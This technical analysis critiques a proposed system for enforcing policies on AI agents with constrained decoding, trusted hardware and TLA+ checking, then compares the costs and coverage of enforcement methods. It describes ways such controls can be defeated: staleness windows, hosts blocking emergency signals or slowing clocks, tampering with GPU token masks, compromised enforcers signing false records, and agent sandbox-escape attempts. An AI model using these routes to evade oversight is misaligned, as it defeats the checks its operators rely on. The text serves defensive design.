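Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a system that combines constrained decoding, trusted hardware, frequent policy updates and a TLA+ model. It is a useful test of the argument because it addresses most of the premises in one design. In its main example, 5,000 medical agents each make 100 recommendations an hour, and a regulator halves the maximum dose of vincristine, a cancer drug, from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. EHV would respond as follows:

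1. An authorised issuer signs the new limit and sends it to every machine.
2. Each machine merges the update into its copy of the policy. The copies are conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which means that machines with the same updates end up with the same policy, whatever order the updates arrived in.
3. The enforcer, inside a TEE, compiles the policy into an automaton.
4. Once per epoch, a period of 60 seconds in this example, the machine attests to the hash of its policy. It relies on that result until the next epoch, because each remote attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds.
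5. While the model writes a recommendation, the automaton excludes every token that would take the dose above 0.75.

In the first version of Sharma's paper, a parser turned the model's free text into structured actions before the check, and Sharma acknowledged that the parser was unverified. The second version replaces the parser with constrained decoding. This removes one weak point but makes the system depend more on the grammar, which Sharma explicitly assumes is correct. Sharma also concedes that a dose within the permitted range can still do harm by interacting with another drug.

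Step 3 has a problem that bears on premise 2. Sharma proposes to turn a context-free grammar into a finite automaton by subset construction, but that method starts from a finite automaton, not a grammar. A finite automaton also can't match every context-free grammar, because it can't keep track of unlimited nesting. A developer could cap the depth of nesting, but the automaton would then enforce a different rule from the grammar's. A simple dose limit doesn't need nesting, so the example would still work.

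### What the EHV model checks

The TLA+ model in the first version has four variables: the policy, the pending action, whether the network is connected, and the decision, which is to permit, deny or escalate to a human. Its safety invariant is:

`for every action a: if a is invalid under the policy, the decision is DENY`

Sharma ran TLC with three actions (a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a case for escalation) and up to five policy versions. TLC generated 1,738 states, of which 324 were distinct, and found no violations or deadlocks.

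TLC stopped at a depth of 8 because there were no new states left to explore, so the result covers runs of any length in this configuration. The configuration is limited to one agent, three actions and five policy versions. Sharma defends these limits with the small-scope hypothesis but acknowledges that the model omits several agents acting at once, realistic conflicts between updates and an unlimited series of policy versions.

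Those omissions matter because replicated policies are most likely to go wrong when updates conflict. In the first version, the update with the later timestamp takes effect. If one official lowers the vincristine limit and another, who hasn't seen that change, later issues a version of the same rule with the old limit, every machine could end up with the old limit. Their copies would match, but the policy could still be wrong. The second version orders updates by what each issuer had already seen, which can reveal such a conflict, but somebody still has to decide how to resolve it.

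For comparison, Microsoft's *TLA+ Specifications* cover the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), software for running shared services in TEEs. Checking them exhaustively takes minutes to days on a 128-core machine. Even exhaustive checking doesn't establish premise 3. When Wilde and colleagues compiled CCF for SGX, the measurement didn't match, and they had to ask the developers why.

The invariant describes how EHV's decision logic is meant to handle an invalid action, so a model whose decision step denies invalid actions satisfies it almost by construction. The check is still useful for showing that an update or network failure can't disturb a decision in the model, but it provides no evidence that the deployed program evaluates doses correctly or compiles the grammar faithfully.

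The second version adds a fifth variable for the automaton's state but reports the same counts. An extra variable that could vary independently would normally increase the number of distinct states, so the counts probably come from the older model.

The new variable supports a second invariant, under which the enforcer switches to a new automaton only if the text written so far is valid under that automaton. This prevents the automaton from ending up in an undefined state, but the enforcer should also discard the unfinished recommendation when it can't switch. Suppose the model has already written "1." when the limit falls to 0.75. No permitted dose begins that way, so the enforcer can't switch, and if it kept the old automaton, the model could finish writing 1.5.

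### The staleness window

Caching attestation creates a delay that the model doesn't cover. Suppose a machine attests at the start of a 60-second epoch and a new dose limit arrives one second later. By Sharma's analysis, the limit takes effect only at the next epoch, 59 seconds after it arrived. The agents together take 500,000 actions an hour, so the number under the old policy is at most:

`500,000 / 3,600 × 59 ≈ 8,194`

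An update that arrived just after the attestation would wait almost 60 seconds, which gives about 8,333. If updates arrive at random times, the average is about half that.

The safety invariant doesn't hold for the whole system if "policy" means the newest policy, because during the window the enforcer permits doses that the newest policy forbids. The model has no variable for an epoch or a clock, so TLC didn't check the length of the delay. It did check that every update eventually arrives, but not that it arrives within a set time.

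Sharma compares the 8,194 actions with 168 million under a conventional process, in which a change takes 14 days to reach the agents, and calls this an improvement of five orders of magnitude. The ratio is about 20,500, or just over four orders of magnitude. The comparison also favours EHV because the 14 days include protocol review, committee approval and staff training, while the 59 seconds begin when a signed update reaches the machine. Hospitals using EHV would still have to review the change, and somebody would have to write and test the grammar. A fair comparison would set the 59 seconds against the time a conventional system needs after approval.

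Most actions under an old policy are harmless. Sharma assumes that 0.03 per cent of recommendations would break the new limit. At that rate, the old process would allow 50,400 excessive doses, and EHV would allow two or three.

EHV's main target is a delay of less than one millisecond, and Sharma defines this delay as the time between a policy decision and its enforcement. But the cached design can take up to about a minute to enforce a decision. Even the emergency procedure, which forces an early attestation, takes up to a second to reach the machines. Only the check on each token could plausibly take less than a millisecond. According to the second version, nobody has measured this on real hardware. It describes five planned tests, including one of a policy change in the middle of an epoch.

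The window could be much shorter with the same hardware. Each agent averages 100 recommendations an hour, so if each had its own enforcer, attesting before every recommendation would raise the rate from one attestation a minute to about 1.7. The extra 200 milliseconds per recommendation would hardly matter to a doctor. If many agents shared an enforcer, one attestation per second would serve them all and reduce the number of actions under an old policy to about 139. The enforcer could also apply a signed update as soon as it arrived and use attestation only to detect updates that somebody had withheld.

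Emergency attestations don't shorten the worst-case window if a hostile host can block the signal, because the window then stays open until the epoch ends. An attacker could also overload the system with false emergency signals, so Sharma requires each signal to be signed and accepts at most one every half epoch. A second urgent update could therefore wait up to 30 seconds, during which the agents would take about 4,170 actions.

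### Masking on a graphics processor

EHV's enforcement depends on where the software applies the mask that excludes forbidden tokens. The second version's architecture diagram and integration rules place this step in the virtual machine's encrypted memory. Its threat model instead describes masking as a GPU operation that the processor's side-channel protections don't cover. According to the threat model, the TEE can also prepare the mask in advance and copy it to a "secure GPU memory buffer".

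Premise 4 fails with an ordinary GPU, because the machine's operator controls the GPU and could replace the mask with one that permits everything, or change the chosen tokens afterwards. The enforcer would still have run at every step, and its measurement would be correct, but its decisions would no longer constrain the output.

A confidential GPU could protect the mask, and Sharma lists NVIDIA's H100 in confidential mode among the hardware EHV could use. The verifier would then have to check the GPU's attestation together with the enforcer's, as Omega does, and the software that runs the model on the GPU would become part of the trusted computing base.

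Each mask depends only on tokens that the model has already chosen, so the TEE can prepare the next mask while the GPU computes scores. Sharma, however, describes masks based on "predicted" states of the automaton. If a prediction is wrong, the mask is for a different point in the grammar and could allow a forbidden token.

A simpler solution is to check the finished recommendation again inside the TEE before releasing it. The GPU could then be untrusted, since the enforcer would refuse any forbidden recommendation that resulted from tampering with the mask. Sharma's pseudocode already contains most of this check. At every step it runs the automaton over all the earlier tokens, so a forbidden token would cause a refusal one step later. No step follows the last token, so the enforcer would need one more check at the end. It would also have to release exactly the text it checked.

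### Halting when attestation is unavailable

If a machine can't renew its attestation before the epoch ends, EHV refuses everything:

`if time since last attestation > length of epoch, deny every action`

This is always safe for rules like R1 and R2, since an agent that does nothing breaks neither. But doing nothing wouldn't satisfy a rule that requires an action, such as alerting a nurse when a patient's heart rate falls.

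The halt also lets attackers stop every agent that depends on the attestation service by cutting the connection to it for more than a minute. Sharma acknowledges this risk and recommends several routes to the service, with backups in other regions. A company could also exempt a few actions from the halt, but it would have to promise that no future policy would restrict them, because a machine that has lost contact can't receive policy updates.

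The rule requires a reliable measure of elapsed time, which vector clocks don't provide. Sharma's second version uses them to order updates by recording what each machine has already received, and describes this as removing the dependence on physical clocks. A machine still needs a physical clock to determine that 60 seconds have passed. If a hostile host made the virtual machine's clock run at half speed, the enforcer would wait two minutes before halting, and the agents could take about 16,700 actions under an old policy. EHV would need a clock that the host can't alter.

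The second version lists eight limitations, twice as many as the first, including the availability problem, the small model and the amount of code inside the TEE. It also overstates the protection that halting provides. Sharma writes that the system fails closed if any of its assumptions is violated, but the enforcer can do this only for violations it can detect, such as a lost connection. A mistaken grammar or a successful attack on the hardware produces no signal.

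Sharma notes that an attacker who ran code inside the TEE would control both the merging of policies and the filtering of tokens. Such an attacker could ignore a valid policy, permit a forbidden dose, and sign a record showing a permitted one. Sharma argues that a compromised enforcer couldn't forge policies, because the keys for signing them are kept elsewhere, and that outside auditors would still check its records. But this attack doesn't require forging a policy, and the records the auditors check could be false.

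## What enforcement costs and what it covers

Supporting the six premises takes money and work, and even an enforcer that meets them all can make an agent less useful. A company has to estimate five costs separately, because they depend on different things:

- Delay: the time that each check adds to an action.
- Hardware: the price of confidential machines and the speed they lose.
- False blocks: permitted, harmless actions that the enforcer refuses.
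- Policy work: writing rules, labelling data and keeping both up to date.
- Lost availability: work that stops because part of the enforcement system has failed.

### A delay budget for one tool call

Evaluating a rule is fast. For R1, the enforcer updates one bit with a few logical operations, which take nanoseconds on a modern processor. For R2, it looks for a matching approval in a short list, which might take a microsecond. Getting the necessary facts usually takes much longer. Checking the company directory to see whether an address is external takes milliseconds, having a language model classify a document can take seconds, and getting a human's approval can take minutes.

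In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) timed a complete check of the user's role, the agent's permitted tools, the type of data, the remaining budget and any human approval. It took 71 milliseconds at the median and 184 at the 95th percentile, compared with 38 and 91 for a simpler enforcer that used only roles and tool lists. The paper doesn't give separate times for rule evaluation and lookups, but evaluating a few yes-or-no conditions can't take tens of milliseconds, so most of the time presumably went on other work, such as fetching data.

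Suppose the accounts agent's model takes three seconds to propose a tool call that runs a script. The table estimates what enforcement adds.

| Component | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rule evaluation | 0.001 ms | Assumption |
| Fetching the facts | 71 ms | Median for the whole check in Tripathi and colleagues |
| System-call tracing | 100 ms | 10,000 system calls at an assumed 10 microseconds each |
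| Attestation | 10 ms | 200 ms once a minute, spread over 20 tool calls |
| Total | 181 ms | About 6% of the model's three seconds |

Attesting before every call would raise the total to 371 milliseconds, or about 12 per cent. Tracing could delay some commands much more. At the same assumed rate, a build that made a million system calls would take ten seconds longer. For most tool calls, though, the user would hardly notice the delay unless the enforcer had to wait for a person.

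### False blocks on long tasks

Suppose an enforcer wrongly refuses 0.5 per cent of harmless actions, and each refusal is independent of the others. A task of 200 harmless actions then has a probability of 0.995^200, or about 0.37, of running without interruption, so the enforcer interrupts about 63 per cent of such tasks. To interrupt only 5 per cent of them, it would have to wrongly refuse only about 0.026 per cent of harmless actions, or one in 3,900.

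In practice, false blocks tend to cluster, because a rule that misjudges a command once will usually misjudge it again. At a false-block rate of 0.5 per cent, the average is one false block per task whether or not they cluster. If they all fell in one task out of every twenty, the enforcer would interrupt only 5 per cent of tasks, but each of those tasks would have 20 false blocks and would probably fail.

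Published false-block rates are hard to compare because some are percentages of actions and others are percentages of runs. Tether's rates of 2.3 and 5.0 per cent are percentages of runs. Tripathi and colleagues report that their enforcer intervened in 4.2 per cent of harmless actions, in runs that averaged only about three actions. At that rate, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would face more than eight false interventions on average.

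False blocks also take up people's time. If somebody needs two minutes to overrule each one, a false-block rate of 0.5 per cent adds an average of 0.6 seconds per action, more than three times the 0.18 seconds in the delay budget. Better rules may therefore speed up agents more than a faster policy engine would.

### How many tasks agents still complete

An interrupted agent may still finish its task by getting approval or finding a permitted method. Researchers measure this by comparing completion rates with and without enforcement.

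| System and test | Without the enforcement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent on SOPBench, live | 91% | 90% |
| ContrAgent on AgentDojo, replayed | 72.6% | 71.8% |
| Policy algebra, compared with role and tool lists | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| AttestMCP with data flow between servers forbidden | 94.2% | 61.8% |
| ProbGuard on household tasks, strictest threshold | 59.4% | 10.4% |

The loss depends mostly on how often legitimate tasks need what the rule forbids. SOPBench's procedures leave a permitted way to do each legitimate task, but many useful tasks consist of moving data from one server to another. The AgentDojo replay may overstate the loss because it counted a task as failed if any action was blocked.

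The policy algebra of Tripathi and colleagues combines restrictions so that none can cancel another. When one agent delegates to a second, the second works under the stricter of their two security profiles. It can use only the tools both may use, and it needs human approval if either agent would. Delegation weakened the profile in 31 of 188 cases under the simpler enforcer and in none under the algebra's enforcer.

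The paper calls an agent capable if some run reaches the goal, and reliably capable if some run reaches it while every action complies with the policy. This distinction affects how to interpret the drop in task completion from 90.7 to 86.9 per cent. The simpler enforcer let 277 forbidden actions through, and some of the tasks completed under it may have depended on them. The policy is meant to prevent such completions. The loss of legitimate work could therefore be smaller than 3.8 percentage points, but the paper reports only overall completion. The loss compared with no enforcement could be larger, because the simpler enforcer already imposed some restrictions.

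Enforcement can also help preserve an agent's work. Once an agent has used a set share of its budget without saving anything, the algebra's enforcer steers it towards actions that produce a draft, checkpoint or other lasting result. Of the 44 runs that used up their budget under the simpler enforcer, 18 saved nothing, compared with none under the algebra. The test didn't measure the quality of the saved results.

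### The price of confidential hardware

An enforcer for R1 or R2 needs only a confidential virtual machine, which is cheap. For SEV-SNP, AWS adds 10 per cent to the normal hourly rate on shared servers and nothing when a customer rents a whole server. A January 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists an extra $2.008 a month per virtual processor for SEV-SNP, or about $8 a month for a machine with four, plus a charge for memory.

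If the company also wants to hide the model and its prompts from the operator, it usually needs a confidential GPU. Forough and colleagues cite a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent, based on *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), which tested a small model, Llama2 7B, on one rented H100. The loss fell from 7.5 to 4.4 per cent with longer inputs and larger batches. Larger batches give the GPU more computation for roughly the same amount of encrypted communication with the main processor. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

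*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses with two models on Google Cloud. It reports that throughput "drops by" 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but it divides each difference by the throughput in confidential mode. Relative to normal throughput, the drops are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent. The published percentages measure how much extra capacity would make up for the loss.

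The results also depend on load. With 32 requests in progress, the larger model's median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. The confidential machine had already reached its maximum throughput, while the normal one could still take more requests. A company that tested only under light load could therefore buy too few machines.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains much of the variation. A GPU runs a series of small programs called kernels. In confidential mode, the main processor sends each launch command over an encrypted channel, which raised the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simulated step with 181 launches, confidential mode increased the total time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software recorded the whole step in advance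 and launched it as one unit, confidential mode increased the time only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which has a commercial interest in low overheads. But they compared the two modes on the same machine and also report unfavourable results.

| Study | Hardware and workload | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
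| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned software, long outputs | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software, long outputs | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% |

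Using more GPUs raises the overhead because they exchange more encrypted data. The long-output tests used a model with 229 billion parameters, while Forough and colleagues say most benchmarks cover models with 1 to 70 billion. These figures exclude attestation and the time to start a confidential machine, and they don't measure how performance changes when many agents share a GPU.

A company running a small private model for one accounts agent might not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that generating text in small batches cost up to twice as much on a confidential GPU as on a confidential CPU, but the two cost about the same at 128 requests per batch. Using a CPU also avoids the limited choice of confidential GPU machines. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* listed one machine type in three zones when it announced the general availability of confidential H100 machines.

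### Policy work and lost availability

Many of the misses that Tripathi and colleagues recorded came from poor data about tools and documents, such as a wrong confidentiality label, a missing risk tag on an action, or outdated details of a service. Someone has to correct such data whenever the company adds a tool or reorganises its files, so policy work continues for as long as the agent runs.

They propose repairing the policy after each failed test. If Π is the current set of rules and F the set of failed cases, then:

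`new Π = Π ∪ Repair(F)`

Each failed case also becomes a permanent test, which stops old faults from returning. However, every rule change in the example repairs tightens the policy or adds a review, and none of the examples starts from a rule that wrongly blocked a legitimate request. A company that followed only this procedure would gradually make its agent less useful, so it also needs a way to relax rules that block legitimate work. Model checking can help by finding which requests a relaxed rule would newly permit.

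With attestation, outsiders such as the bank also have to approve every new version of the enforcer and keep their firmware requirements up to date. The staff time for this may cost more than renting the confidential machine.

Each component that must work before the agent can act also reduces availability. If the payment service, the enforcer and the attestation service each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three work at the same time 99.7 per cent of the time. Payments would be unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 with the payment service alone.

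Confidential virtual machines can add planned interruptions. AWS gives customers 14 days' notice before it maintains a shared server that hosts SEV-SNP virtual machines, and customers then have to stop or restart their virtual machines to move them to another server.

### Why one percentage can't describe coverage

Coverage has at least four dimensions:

- Actions: which actions reach the enforcer in a form it can recognise.
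- Rules: which policies it can express and decide.
- Adversaries: whose attempts to disable or evade it would fail.
- Runs: which possible runs somebody has checked before deployment.

These have no common unit, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. An enforcer that observed every action still couldn't enforce R1 if it could apply only tool lists. The bank's enforcer for R2 covers every payment from the company's account but none of the agent's messages. A proof could cover that enforcer's behaviour in runs of any length, but someone with physical access to the server might still defeat the enforcer.

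Even within one dimension, an average can mislead because it depends on the mix of actions tested. Tripathi and colleagues report that their enforcer intervened in 94.8 per cent of forbidden actions. The rate was 100 per cent for attempts to weaken a security profile through delegation, but only 79.1 per cent (34 of 43) for attempts to escape the sandbox or reach the network. If the test had included ten times as many escape attempts and the enforcer had stopped the same share of them, the overall figure would have been 89.8 per cent. An attacker could make only escape attempts. If each independently had a 20.9 per cent chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 0.69.

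The 94.8 per cent figure also combines three different outcomes. Of the 798 interventions, 619 were refusals, 121 were requests for human approval and 58 redirected the agent to save its work. An approval request prevents harm only if the human says no. The rate for refusals alone is 73.5 per cent.

The paper also defines a design coverage score, the share of listed threats and requirements for which the system has at least one control. A control counts if it enforces a rule, monitors an action or records evidence, so a system that only logged actions could score 100 per cent. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that coverage "is not proof of security". The score is useful for finding threats that the system has no control for, but not for estimating how many attacks would fail.

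### The methods compared

Most of these methods work best in combination, because each leaves something for another to cover.

| Method | Main costs | What it covers | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool lists and other rules without history | Keeping the lists current | Single calls through a gateway, with checks of every possible request in advance | The gateway, the facts it uses, and the absence of other routes |
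| Temporal monitor | Event mapping, fact lookups and false blocks | Rules about order, time and approval | The same, plus the record of past events |
| System-call tracing with data labels | Tracing delay, and limits on background processes | Files and connections that scripts use on one machine | The kernel, the tracer and the initial labels |
| Language-model judge | Another model call for each action | Rules about meaning, without a guarantee | The judge's accuracy and resistance to planted instructions |
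| Bounded model checking | Building a model before deployment | Every run of the model up to a fixed length | The match between model and code, and longer runs |
| Machine-checked proof | Expert work before deployment | Runs of any length, for the stated property | The specification, the compiler and the event mapping |
| TEE with attestation | Hardware premium, restarts and approval of new versions | Tampering by the machine's operator | The chip maker, the firmware, physical security and the measured code |
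| Signed records | Storage and auditors' time | Later changes to recorded actions | The recorder's keys and the completeness of the record |

### Three deployments

**A personal coding assistant.** When a developer runs a coding agent on her own laptop, the main dangers are mistakes by the agent and instructions that attackers have planted in code or web pages. A sandbox with system-call tracing suits these dangers because much of the agent's work happens inside scripts. Coding tasks can involve hundreds of actions, so false blocks are likely to be the biggest burden. She can reduce it by letting the agent change files in a disposable copy and reviewing the result once, instead of approving each command. The review may also catch malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit.

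Trusted hardware adds nothing to enforcement here because the developer owns the machine, writes the policy and bears any loss. She has no separate operator to guard against and doesn't need to convince anyone else that the policy is enforced. She still needs to keep the agent from gaining administrator rights, but ordinary isolation between programs can do that. If she uses a remote model, confidential inference could hide her code from the provider's administrators, but it wouldn't restrict what the agent does on her laptop.

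**A payments agent in a company's own data centre** takes fewer actions, but each mistake can be expensive. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds doesn't matter, and it's reasonable to have a person approve every large payment. The company should put the payment credential in a small enforcer on a separate machine and verify the code that applies R2. A TEE would help if the company worried about its own administrators, particularly those who work remotely and can't open the server.

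The bank has less reason to rely on that TEE, because the company controls the building and could attack the hardware. The bank can avoid this problem for R2 by applying the rule itself. The company's approvers would sign each payment order above 10,000 with keys that the agent can't use, and the bank would check the signature, amount and time. Attestation would then add nothing to the bank's assurance about R2, because the bank wouldn't need to know what software the company ran. It would still have to trust the company to guard the approvers' keys. The bank can't apply R1 itself, because it doesn't handle the agent's messages.

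**An agent that one party runs for another.** Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs a client's accounts agent on a rented cloud server. The client bears the loss if payroll data leaks but can't inspect the server. Trusted hardware, unlike the software methods, lets the client check which enforcer and policy are running before it releases its records and credentials. The firm is also less likely to attack the hardware physically because the server is in a third party's data centre. A 10 per cent premium on one virtual machine is a small price for this.

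The agent's prompts need protection too, since they contain the client's records. If the agent uses an outside model, the records leave the protected machine, and the client has to trust the model's provider or require attestation from it. Running the model on a confidential GPU would keep the records inside but slow the model down, by an amount that depends heavily on how well the firm tunes its software.

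The TEE can't correct a faulty policy, label or enforcer, and it can't keep the service running. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that an operator can terminate a workload or refuse to run it. If the bookkeeping firm shut the machine down on payday, attestation wouldn't help the client, which would need another way to pay its staff.
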